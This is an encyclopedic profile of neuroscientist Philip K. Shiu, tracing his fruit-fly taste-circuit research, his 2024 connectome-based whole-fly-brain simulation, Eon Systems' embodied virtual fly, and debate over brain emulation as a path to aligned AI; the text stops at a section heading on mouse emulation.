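# Philip K. Shiu: From Fly Taste Research to Whole-Brain Modeling

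## Shiu's training and his work on how flies decide to eat

Philip K. Shiu is a neuroscientist who studies the brain of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, and builds computer models of it. As a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, he traced the circuit that makes a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. He was then first author of a 2024 model that simulated the whole adult fly brain, and he is now Head of Engineering at Eon Systems, a brain emulation startup. The model, which The New York Times (2024) called a virtual fly brain, drew Shiu into an argument about how much of a brain's function one can infer from its wiring alone. His feeding research matters to that argument because he and his colleagues checked the feeding circuit's wiring in living flies, one type of neuron at a time.

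### Gene silencing in worms

Shiu's doctoral research at Harvard was on RNA interference (RNAi), not the brain. In RNAi, double-stranded RNA silences genes with a matching sequence. The effect is especially strong in the worm *C. elegans* because its cells amplify it. They cut the double-stranded RNA into short pieces that bind to the matching messenger RNA, and an enzyme then makes many more secondary pieces. In his thesis, *Efficient RNA Interference in C. Elegans Requires the Putative RNA Helicase RDE-12* (2017), Shiu identified the gene *rde-12* and showed that worms need its protein to build up or maintain those secondary pieces.

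He also co-authored *The DEAD box helicase RDE-12 promotes amplification of RNAi in cytoplasmic foci* (Yang, Vallandingham and colleagues, 2014), which located RDE-12 at particular spots in the cell and proposed that it brings the amplifying machinery to the targeted messenger RNA. Another co-author, the Harvard biologist Craig Hunter, studies how silencing RNA spreads through the worm's body, the subject of *SID-1 Domains Important for dsRNA Import in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Whangbo, Weisman and colleagues, 2017).

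Shiu reached the thesis's other main result while working out why *rde-12* had turned up in a search for genes that move double-stranded RNA between cells, even though its protein acts only within the cell that makes it. He found that the muscle of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, resists RNAi in the first generation exposed to it but not in the second. Silencing in that muscle depends on a form of RNAi that works in the cell nucleus. Nuclear RNAi has a critical period, in which early exposure silences genes more strongly than late exposure, and mutations in genes of the Rb pathway lengthen that period. *Impairment of proteasome-associated deubiquitinating enzyme Uchl5/UBH-4 affects autophagy*, a later study by other researchers of how worm cells break down their own contents, also reports no effect in the pharynx after one generation of RNAi and a clear effect after two.

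The biography for Shiu's talk *Towards embodied, whole brain emulations* lists a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, an F32 postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institutes of Health, and a fellowship from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on neurotechnology, AI security and other emerging technologies. At Berkeley he joined the laboratory of Kristin Scott, who studies taste in flies.

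### Mapping a circuit and testing it

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses where they pass signals to one another. Synapses are too small and densely packed to distinguish with an ordinary light microscope, so researchers cut a brain into very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. They then stack the pictures in a computer and follow every neuron's branches from one picture to the next. Biologists published the first connectome, of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, in 1986.

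The fly brain is several hundred times larger. Davi Bock's laboratory made a three-dimensional image of one adult female's brain from 21 million pictures, according to the Association of American Universities. The FlyWire collaboration turned this image into a connectome, using software to make a first attempt at separating the neurons and people to correct its errors. It finished the map in 2023. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* explains that the map, in its simplest form, is a table with about 139,000 rows and as many columns, one for each neuron. Each entry gives the strength of the connection between two cells. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons never touch.

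Such a table gives no direct information about what any neuron does. To find that out, fly researchers rely heavily on two techniques.

Optogenetics switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Experimenters breed flies whose neurons make a light-sensitive protein, such as CsChrimson, which makes a neuron fire under red light, or GtACR1, which silences a neuron when lit. The hard part is getting the protein into only one type of neuron. Geneticists do this by splitting a genetic switch into two halves and putting each half under the control of a different stretch of DNA, so that only the few cells containing both halves make the protein.

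Calcium imaging records neurons' activity instead of causing it. When a neuron fires, calcium flows in and makes a fluorescent protein inside the cell glow more brightly. The experimenter opens what The Brown Daily Herald (2026) called the fly's equivalent of a skull and watches the glow through a microscope.

Feeding suits both techniques because it begins with a movement that is easy to see and count. When sugar touches a hungry fly's mouthparts, the fly extends its proboscis, the jointed tube through which it eats. Gustatory receptor neurons (GRNs) detect the sugar, and separate sets of them respond to water, salt and bitter compounds. Their fibers run to the subesophageal zone, at the bottom of the brain, close to the input branches of the motor neurons that move the proboscis. That closeness had long suggested that a short local circuit connects taste to movement, but by the early 2020s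 researchers had linked only a few isolated neurons between the GRNs and the motor neurons to the start of feeding.

### From a taste of sugar to the proboscis

In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) set out to fill the gap. They started from 17 fibers in the right half of the brain that earlier work had classed as probable sugar GRNs from their shape and connections. They then followed the synapses outward to the next cells, called second-order neurons. They did much of this by hand, scrolling through the images and marking the center of each branch until the marks formed a skeleton of the cell. They counted something as a synapse only if they could see at least three of a synapse's four characteristic structures.

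The team fully reconstructed 15 second-order neurons of 12 types. When they compared these with FlyWire's newly available automated reconstruction, they found that their list included 14 of the 15 neurons with the most synapses from sugar GRNs.

Shiu and his colleagues also worked backward from one of the several motor neurons that move the proboscis. They chose the well-studied MN9, which lifts the rostrum, the proboscis's largest segment. They traced the cells that feed into MN9 and looked for places where these met the cells they had reached from the sugar side. They found three layers between the taste neurons and MN9: second-order neurons, third-order neurons, and premotor neurons that connect directly to MN9. Some second-order neurons also connect directly to premotor neurons, so a signal can reach MN9 across either three or four synapses.

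The researchers next tested whether these neurons drive feeding. They compared the shapes of the traced cells with a library of fly lines and obtained genetic access to nine types of second-order neuron. Seven of the nine types, when switched on with light, made flies extend the proboscis with no sugar present. This showed that the neurons can trigger the behavior, but not that they normally do, since strong artificial firing may push a signal down a path that the fly seldom uses. So the team also silenced neurons in hungry flies and offered them real sugar. With a 50 millimolar sucrose solution (about 17 grams per liter), silencing any one of six of those seven types made flies extend the proboscis less often. At 100 millimolar, silencing reduced extension for only two types.

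Shiu and his colleagues interpret this as partial redundancy, which fits the wiring, since several parallel routes connect the sugar GRNs to MN9. When the taste is weak, losing one route can leave too little drive to move the proboscis. A stronger taste activates the remaining routes enough to make up for most single losses.

The team ran the same two experiments on the deeper neurons it could target, which were two third-order types, Fdg and Bract, and one premotor type, Roundup. Activating each type produced robust proboscis extension, but silencing any of them had no detectable effect, even at 50 millimolar. With 40 to 70 flies in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The paper's abstract calls most neurons in the pathway "necessary and sufficient" for proboscis extension, but "necessary" applies only in a narrow sense, because silencing a single type made the behavior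 rarer under some conditions and never abolished it.

The team then used calcium imaging to test how the neurons respond to different tastes. Of the ten types imaged in hungry flies, eight responded to sugar and none to bitter. One of the eight, Phantom, responded just as much to water, while another type, Usnea, responded to water alone. Fdg did not respond to any taste on the proboscis, but it did respond when the researchers activated sugar GRNs with light, so its natural input may come from taste cells on the legs or in the throat.

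The wiring only partly matched the recordings. The second-order neurons receive no synapses from the probable bitter GRNs, which is consistent with their lack of response to bitter tastes. They do receive synapses from probable water GRNs, but those connections did not correctly predict which neurons would respond to water. The team suggested that the mismatch could come from the fly's internal state, interactions elsewhere in the network, or mistakes in the original sorting of the GRNs, which was based only on anatomy and connections. They had some evidence that internal state matters. One second-order type, Clavicle, responded only to sugar in hungry flies, but responded to both sugar and water in flies with a chemically induced state resembling thirst.

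### Where hunger and bitterness act

A hungry fly extends its proboscis more readily than a fed one. Earlier work had shown that hunger makes the sugar GRNs more sensitive, but not whether it also changes anything deeper in the brain. This is hard to test with real sugar, because a change in the sensory cells alters the activity of every cell downstream.

Shiu and colleagues used optogenetics to get around this. If hunger acts at one point in the circuit, artificially activating neurons at or before that point should work better in hungry flies than in fed ones, and activating neurons beyond it should work equally well in both. They tested the circuit one cell type at a time. At each of four light intensities, activating the sugar GRNs caused more extension in hungry flies, while hunger made no difference to the effect of activating MN9. Of all the neurons in between, only two second-order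 types, Clavicle and G2N-1, worked better in hungry flies. Hunger therefore seems to act at the sensory neurons and again at two of the cell types just after them. If it also acted strongly further down, the other second-order neurons should have shown a difference too. The study did not identify the chemical signal that conveys hunger to these cells.

Bitter taste has the opposite effect, so a fly will refuse sugar laced with a bitter compound. Bitter compounds were already known to suppress the sugar GRNs directly. To look for a further mechanism inside the brain, the team traced the connections of the bitter GRNs and found a neuron they named Scapula because it resembles an upside-down shoulder blade. Scapula receives more than 150 synapses from bitter GRNs. It synapses onto two premotor types, Roundup and Rounddown, but not onto any of the sugar neurons earlier in the pathway. A machine-learning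 classifier predicted that Scapula releases glutamate, which often inhibits neurons in flies.

These findings suggested that bitterness blocks feeding near the end of the circuit, just before the command reaches the motor neuron. To test this, the team activated sugar and bitter GRNs with light, which bypasses the suppression at the sensory cells. Roundup responded strongly to sugar GRNs alone and far more weakly when bitter GRNs were active too. G2N-1, which lies directly upstream of Roundup, responded equally in both cases. So the sugar signal passes through the early part of the circuit intact and is inhibited at the premotor stage. The evidence that Scapula is the source of this inhibition is less direct because the experiment manipulated the bitter GRNs, not Scapula itself. That evidence comes from the wiring and the predicted transmitter.

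Sweet and bitter signals also meet outside the premotor stage. Brown University (2026) announced in March the discovery of a pair of neurons, called SELK, that receive both. According to The Brown Daily Herald, sweetness makes these neurons release acetylcholine, which promotes feeding, while bitterness makes them release leucokinin, which stops it. The same cell can thus promote or stop feeding, which a count of its synapses would not reveal.

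### The limits of tracing by hand

The 2022 circuit was a minimal path through a much larger network. Its 15 second-order neurons receive only 21% of the synapses that the sugar GRNs make, and its premotor neurons supply about 13% of the input to MN9. Some of the remaining synapses belong to small fragments that are hard to assign to any cell, but many must belong to neurons that nobody had traced. The third-order neurons in the study were a small subset of those visible in FlyWire. The team also stopped at one motor neuron, although a full extension involves others that straighten the rest of the proboscis and open its tip. Even with a complete map, the activity that a given amount of sugar produces in MN9 would have to be calculated, because many parallel routes lead there, some excitatory and some inhibitory.

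FlyWire made the calculation possible by supplying the rest of the neurons, and the feeding study provided results to check it against. Shiu and his colleagues knew which neurons move the proboscis when activated, which respond to sugar, and where bitter taste blocks the signal. A simulation that activates the sugar GRNs should therefore produce activity in the same neurons and in MN9, and adding bitter input should reduce that activity. The Transmitter describes a taste simulation of this kind, in which activity reached neurons already known to help move the proboscis.

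Agreement between the hand tracing and FlyWire on which cells connect would mean little, because both come from the same images of the same fly and are almost guaranteed to match. The light experiments and calcium recordings are the real test because they came from other, living flies. They include some results that a model built from synapses alone has no obvious way to reproduce, especially the extra effect of G2N-1 and Clavicle in hungry flies, since the same wiring has to serve the fly before and after a meal.

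## The 2024 model of the whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated every neuron in a version of the FlyWire map to calculate how activity spreads from the senses to the motor neurons. They gave all the neurons the same simple firing rule, so any difference in behavior between two neurons had to come from their connections and predicted neurotransmitters.

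Others had tried to simulate the fly brain. The 2018 paper *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes a network of 20,089 neurons, but its builders had to predict the connections from a database of neuron images. Shiu's team instead used synapses that FlyWire had located in a single brain.

### How the model works

The model contains the 127,400 neurons that FlyWire's contributors had proofread in version 630 of the map. The later version 783 has 139,255. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from version 630 were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, and the optic lobes were about 80% complete. The missing neurons should therefore have little effect on simulations of taste.

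Each connection has a weight, which is the number of synapses from one neuron to the other, multiplied by a fixed strength per synapse and by a sign. The sign comes from software that predicts which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory and gives its outgoing connections negative weights. It treats all other neurons as excitatory.

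The firing rule is a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that biologists find plausible. The neuron adds up its inputs, its voltage leaks back toward a resting level, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. For neuron *i*, with voltage *v* and an input variable *g*, the equations are:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron *j* fires

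A spike in neuron *j* makes *g* jump by the weight of the connection, *w*. The voltage then moves toward the level set by *g*, while *g* fades. After neuron *i* fires, its voltage returns to rest and stays there briefly.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, T | 20 ms |
| Decay time of the input, τ | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
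| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms |
| Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV |

Suppose that a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input variable jumps by 27.5 mV, but the voltage responds slowly and the input fades quickly, so the voltage rises by only 4.3 mV. The neuron does not fire, because it needs a rise of 7 mV to reach the threshold. For an input jump of size *w*, solving the equations gives a voltage rise of (*w*/3)(e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5)), with *t* in milliseconds, which peaks after about 9 ms at 16% of *w*. A single spike would need about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire.

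A second spike through the same 100 synapses, 10 ms after the first, would bring the total to about 7.8 mV and cross the threshold. An inhibitory spike through 50 synapses, arriving at the same time as the first excitatory spike, would halve its effect. Whether the neuron fires depends on how often its upstream neurons fire and on what else is active.

Shiu and his colleagues took every value in the table except the last from earlier recordings or models. They chose the last, the strength of a synapse, so that sugar GRNs firing at 100 Hz (100 times a second) would drive MN9 at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. It was the model's only free parameter, and they did not train the model. They contrast this with a deep-network model of the fly's visual system, which had 734 free parameters and had to be trained on a task.

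Every simulated neuron is silent until the experimenter makes a chosen set of neurons spike at random times, at a chosen average rate. To silence a neuron, the experimenter deletes its outputs. The team ran each experiment 30 times, for one simulated second each, and averaged the firing rates. Simulating one second of sugar stimulation took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Predictions about taste

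When the team activated the sugar GRNs on one side, MN9 fired, along with several other proboscis motor neurons. The MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis toward the food. Most of the brain stayed silent. Sugar input at 10 Hz activated 45 neurons, and input at 200 Hz activated 455.

To check that this result depended on the fly's actual wiring, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights while preserving their overall distribution. Sugar input at 100 Hz activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring, because the team had set the strength of a synapse so that this same input would activate MN9. It does rule out the possibility that any network with the same mix of strong and weak connections would respond the same way.

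The circuit that Shiu had traced by 2022 allowed a more detailed check of the model. Experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The effects of silencing were harder to predict. Flies needed five cell types for a normal response to sugar, but silencing only three of these in the model met the cutoff of a 20% fall in MN9 firing. As in living flies, silencing one neuron generally had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak.

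Since the team already knew this circuit, it also ran a broader screen. Sterne and others had earlier bred a collection of fly lines that give access to 138 cell types in the subesophageal zone. Two sets of researchers independently looked for these cells in FlyWire and agreed on 106 of them. The team activated each of the 106 types at 50 Hz in the model and with light in living flies, watching the flies for movement of the rostrum. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them moved the rostrum. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 moved the rostrum.

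The model also made an unexpected prediction about a little-understood group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry. Among other things, these neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, they instead inhibited MN9, though less strongly than the bitter neurons did, and could not fully suppress the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated each kind of neuron with light while offering flies sugar. As the model predicted, both kinds reduced proboscis extension to 50 millimolar sucrose, but only the bitter neurons stopped the flies from responding to a solution 20 times as concentrated.

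The team also used the model to study the taste of water. They compared sugar and water at input rates that each drove MN9 at 40 Hz. Sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common, whereas sugar and bitter shared only two active neurons in a similar comparison. If sugar and water feed into a common pathway, the neurons along it should matter for both tastes. The team silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and five proved necessary in flies. Four of the five types that it predicted were unnecessary proved unnecessary in flies.

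Two of the correct predictions were for Bract and Roundup, neuron types in which calcium imaging in 2022 had not detected a response to water. Shiu and colleagues suggest that silencing experiments may be more sensitive than imaging. Silencing the sugar GRNs also made flies respond less to plain water, although earlier work had linked only the water GRNs to that behavior.

### A second circuit: cleaning the antennae

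The team had used feeding to set the free parameter, so it tested the model on a circuit it had not used for calibration, the one for antennal grooming. Sensory neurons in the antenna's Johnston's organ detect movement and cause the fly to clean its antennae. Earlier experiments had shown that the signal passes through two types of interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.

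The researchers activated 147 of the sensory neurons and looked for cells that affected aDN1. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four of the responding neurons could activate it: aBN1, aDN2 and two others that had almost no effect. By silencing neurons, the researchers identified three cells that affected aDN1: aBN1, aDN2 and a member of the aBN2 class. The simulation had recovered the main parts of the known circuit from only the sensory input and the descending output.

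The model also distinguished between two groups of sensory neurons that look similar on the map. The JO-CE group makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the JO-F group makes 78, but only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1 in the model, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. JO-F probably has a weaker effect because it also excites three inhibitory cells that suppress aBN1. Silencing those three cells in the model let JO-F activate aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in flies.

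### How accurate the model is

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments and found that 91% were correct. Most of these predictions came from the screen of 106 cell types, where the model was right 101 times, or about 95%. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the rostrum, so always predicting "no extension" would still have scored about 87%.

A fairer measure is how well the model identified the 14. It found 10 of them and wrongly included one other cell type, whereas 11 cell types picked at random would include only one or two of the 14. So the model had predictive power, but it missed four of the 14. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report that accuracy without the screen was 84%.

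In a passage that Human Progress quotes, Eon Systems credits the 2024 model with predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That number matches the result of the screen, which concerned one movement of the proboscis, and not the paper's lower overall figure. Most of the tests also concerned whether a neuron responds or matters, not how fast it fires. The team considers the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate and prefers to compare broad differences between conditions.

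### Where it depends on its assumptions

The researchers changed several assumptions to see whether the predictions would still hold. When they altered the strength of a synapse, they adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

| Change to the model | Same prediction as the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| Synapses 30% weaker | 90% | 85% |
| Synapses 30% stronger | 95% | 88% |
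| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

The model does not depend on finely tuned values, though the many easy negatives in the screen inflate these percentages too. The one notable exception was with weaker synapses, which made the water GRNs much less able to activate MN9.

Whether glutamate excites or inhibits matters far more. About 24% of the fly's neurons probably release it, and its effect depends on the receiving cell. Nobody could predict that effect at each connection across the whole brain, so Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. The experiments therefore support the original assumption for this circuit, but they provide little evidence about glutamate in parts of the brain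 that the team did not test.

Activating the Phantom neurons makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects strongly to Scapula, which appears to suppress the premotor neuron Roundup when a fly tastes something bitter. In a living fly, Phantom may lift this suppression by inhibiting Scapula. In the model, every neuron starts out silent, so inhibiting Scapula changes nothing. The model will have the same problem with any circuit that works by lifting constant inhibition.

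Usnea also affects feeding in flies, but in the model it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Shiu's team suspected that it acts through neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that can affect cells without a direct synapse. They reduced the activity of *amontillado*, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea. The flies then behaved as if Usnea were silenced. This supports the explanation but doesn't identify the peptide.

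The model leaves out neuropeptides, the shape of each neuron, the behavior of different receptors, and internal states such as hunger. It also lacks gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, because the electron microscope images do not show them. It treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory signals. Critics outside the team have raised several of these points as objections to wiring-based models in general.

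### The collaboration and the public response

The *Nature* paper has 27 authors, with Shiu first and Kristin Scott last. Several had done earlier work that it relies on. Nils Eckstein and Jan Funke had worked on the neurotransmitter predictions, and Stefanie Hampel and Andrew Seeds, of the University of Puerto Rico, had worked with Romain Franconville on the grooming circuit. Other authors included Nico Spiller and Salil Bidaye of the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience. The Princeton and Cambridge groups behind FlyWire also took part.

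FlyWire was a much larger effort. Princeton University's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain* credits contributors from more than 146 laboratories, who spent 33 person-years correcting and labeling the software's reconstruction. The project's leaders opened the unfinished map to fly researchers from the start and asked them to improve it as they used it. Shiu's team could therefore use version 630 before the consortium published its main account of the map.

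Shiu's documented work with FlyWire is in using the map and identifying cells in it. He is not a lead author of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). For the model, he and his colleagues matched the 106 cell types to their genetic lines. They also re-sorted the taste neurons by their connections, confirming which were likely to detect sugar and which were likely to detect water.

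Shiu, Sterne and colleagues released the model in May 2023, well before its formal publication, in the preprint *A leaky integrate-and-fire computational model based on the connectome*. Shiu and Spiller (2023) made the simulation results freely available in *Drosophila Brain Model*. The code is also public and runs on Brian2, a widely used library for simulating spiking neurons, so other laboratories can activate or silence any neuron in the model.

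The *Nature* paper appeared on 2 October 2024 alongside the main FlyWire papers, and the press treated it as part of the same achievement. Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, quoted Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, as saying that "mind uploading — for a fly, at least — is becoming mainstream science". Seung was not an author of the model, and the paper makes no such claim. It concludes that wiring and neurotransmitter identity can describe complete paths from sensation to motor output "at least at a coarse level".

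Anita Devineni, an Emory neuroscientist outside the consortium, compared the connectome to a genome, which cannot explain function alone but gives researchers a structure to work from. She made the comparison in a *Nature* editorial that Emory University (2024) quotes.

### Using the model to study how flies stop

In *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), including Shiu, used the model to study walking. By activating neurons with light in living flies, they found three types that make a fly halt, which they named Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. They used the model to propose how these neurons overcome the command to walk.

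The researchers adapted the code so that they could switch neurons on partway through a simulation. They activated neurons that promote walking, added each type of halt neuron in turn, and watched which descending neurons fell silent. Foxglove strongly inhibited two of them, called oDN1 and BDN2. The team then bred flies in which it could control each one. Activating either made flies walk, but only silencing BDN2 slowed them down. Recordings showed that BDN2's activity rises and falls with forward speed. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, cites the study as an example of experiments confirming hypotheses drawn from the wiring diagram.

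The model also linked halting to food. Simulated sugar strongly activated Foxglove but only weakly activated Bluebell, and calcium imaging in flies showed the same pattern. Hungry flies no longer stayed on the sugary side of an arena when the researchers silenced Foxglove.

Activating Brake in living flies stopped every kind of walking that the team induced, but in the model it only weakly inhibited BDN2 and left some other walking commands active. Sapkal and colleagues found the reason by testing headless flies, which can still walk backward if the right descending neurons fire. Activating Brake at the same time held these flies still, which showed that it works partly through the ventral nerve cord. There it stiffens the joints of the legs on the ground. The model contains neither the cord nor the legs, so it could simulate only Brake's effects in the brain.

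## The move to Eon Systems and the case for brain emulation

Shiu had moved to Eon Systems by October 2024, when the *Nature* paper on the whole-brain model listed the company as his present address. World Wide (2025), which lists scientific seminars, described him as a neuroscientist at Eon when he spoke at a workshop in February 2025. By March 2026 he was a senior scientist, according to TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of Eon's founders. His most recent title on record is Head of Engineering, from the notice for his May 2026 talk.

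Eon is a San Francisco startup that wants to build whole-brain emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that Shiu co-wrote, defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Eon says on its website, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, that it aims to produce the world's largest connectome and, eventually, a digital human mind.

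Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, previously worked on DNA sequencing. Its chief scientist, Aurelia Song, also leads Nectome, a company that studies how brains physically store memories. Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors, reports a seed round of $3.5 million led by Protocol Labs. Eon plans to map brains with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. It also plans to record the activity of neurons.

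### How the embodied fly works

In early March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly controlled by Shiu's brain model. The work had begun as a side project, according to TBPN. Andregg announced it as the upload of a fruit fly. In the video, the fly follows invisible taste cues toward slices of banana. Virtual dust collects on its body, so it stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and begins to eat.

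In the 2024 simulations, the model's output could not affect its input. In an embodied model, the output moves a virtual body, and that movement changes the input. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains this process, which is easiest to follow through a single behavior, such as grooming.

Virtual dust on the antennae activates touch-sensitive neurons in the brain model, the same Johnston's organ neurons that Shiu's team had used to test the grooming circuit. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and activity spreads to the descending neurons that trigger antennal grooming. The software converts these neurons' activity into a simple command for a controller, a separate program trained to imitate a real fly's movements. The controller moves the joints of the virtual body for another 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the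 fly senses, the software updates the sensory neurons, and the cycle repeats.

Eon acknowledges that 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some behaviors. A neuron firing at 100 Hz also produces only one or two spikes per step, so a command based on its firing rate will be coarse unless the software averages over several steps.

Feeding works similarly. When a leg or the proboscis touches virtual food, the software activates the sugar GRNs, and activity in MN9 triggers proboscis extension. The software uses activity in two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, to control steering. It uses oDN1, one of the two walking neurons from the halting study, to control forward speed, although living flies can maintain their speed without it.

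Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. A fly has far more controls than a car, with more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups. Eon acknowledges this and calls its interface deliberately simplified. The brain model influences when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, while the controllers determine how its legs move. A lifelike walk is therefore evidence that the controllers imitate flies well, but provides little evidence about the brain model.

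### Who built it, and what it leaves out

Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Shiu built the system at Eon. The company describes their work as integrating existing models. The brain model came from Shiu's time at Berkeley. Lappalainen and colleagues had built the model of the fly's visual system, and Wang-Chen and colleagues the current version of NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The walking controllers are slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's own. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, NeuroMechFly's developers had already combined the body with the visual model in 2024. Eon's main addition was to connect both to a model of the whole brain.

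That connection is also where the system depends most on guesswork. The Eon team set by hand, for example, how strongly a patch of dust activates the antennal neurons and how sharply the fly turns when DNa02 fires at a given rate. The team describes these values as somewhat arbitrary. Shiu's 2024 model had only one free parameter, but every such mapping adds at least one more. Eon suggests that recordings from descending neurons in living flies could eventually replace some of the hand-set values.

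The software feeds the visual model's output into the brain model, but Eon calls these signals "decorative" because they do not yet substantially influence the virtual fly's behavior. In the brain model alone, activating neurons that detect looming objects also activates descending neurons involved in escape, but the virtual body cannot yet carry out the escape.

The system also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states. Hunger changes how a real fly's feeding circuit responds to sugar, but the simulated fly has no way to become hungry or full. Its synapses never change, so it cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg (2026) acknowledged in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

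The system also does not include the ventral nerve cord. Andregg explained that the team could not trace the motor neurons into the body because the FlyWire scan covered only the brain. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus have since mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the cord. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) described the burst of online demonstrations that followed, in which people connected the new map to video games and a robot. Most of those with public source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

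Eon expects that producing a wider range of fly behavior than its demonstration showed will require additional learning, more detailed motor connections and more recordings of neural activity. It does not treat the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behavior.

### Shiu's case for emulation

Shiu's February 2025 talk was part of a workshop for the Brain Emulation Challenge, a project of the Carboncopies Foundation. The workshop dealt with methods, such as testing whether a technique correctly recovers the known structure of artificial brain tissue. Shiu made a broader case in the abstract of his May 2026 talk to the Foresight Institute's neurotechnology group, writing that embodied emulations of animals would advance AI and speed up mental health treatment, and "may be a path towards aligned AI".

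The medical argument is that researchers could test treatments on an emulation faster and more cheaply than on living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues give this as one reason for clinicians' interest. Such testing will take much more than the current fly model, which treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. Many psychiatric drugs act on those two systems, often over weeks, and a model without the systems' slower effects could not predict what these drugs would do.

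Andregg argues that emulation could help AI research because evolution has already discovered algorithms for intelligence, which researchers could study in emulations and borrow. A 2026 forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, is skeptical that the effect would be large. It gives a rough estimate, made with help from an AI model, that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

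Shiu states the alignment claim more cautiously than the other two, using "may" instead of "would". Aligned AI acts in accordance with human values. The abstract makes the claim in part of one sentence and gives no argument for it. The 2025 report he co-wrote also gives it one sentence, attributes the hope to "others", and excludes ethical and social questions from its scope.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible way to create software that is aligned with humans simply because it is based on human brains. If a person's values depend on the structure of the brain, a faithful copy should keep them, so nobody would have to write them down or train them into a machine. Andregg adds that such a copy could run faster than a biological brain and so keep up with advanced AI.

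This reasoning applies only to emulations of people. A perfect emulation of a fly or mouse would have the values of that animal, so Shiu's animal emulations could help with alignment in this way only as steps toward human emulation.

The main objection is that a human emulation would come too late. The forum essay's author puts the earliest plausible date in the mid-2040s, but expects AI to match human abilities within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Emulation would also be expensive. The author estimates that one emulated person would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, costing $40,000 an hour. Even at five times normal speed, which the author considers close to the limit, an hour of that person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional.

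The author also doubts that an early emulation would keep the original person's values. Lack of sleep, common drugs and small genetic differences all change how people think and feel, so minor errors in the rules for how synapses change could produce a recognizable but altered person. Such an emulation could be less trustworthy than an AI system that engineers had designed and tested for the purpose.

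The timing argument seems the stronger of the two because it holds even if the copy is perfect. It would be much weaker if governments agreed to halt advanced AI development for long enough. The essay's author thinks such a halt would make the best case for investing in emulation, but considers it unlikely.

### The plan to emulate a mouse

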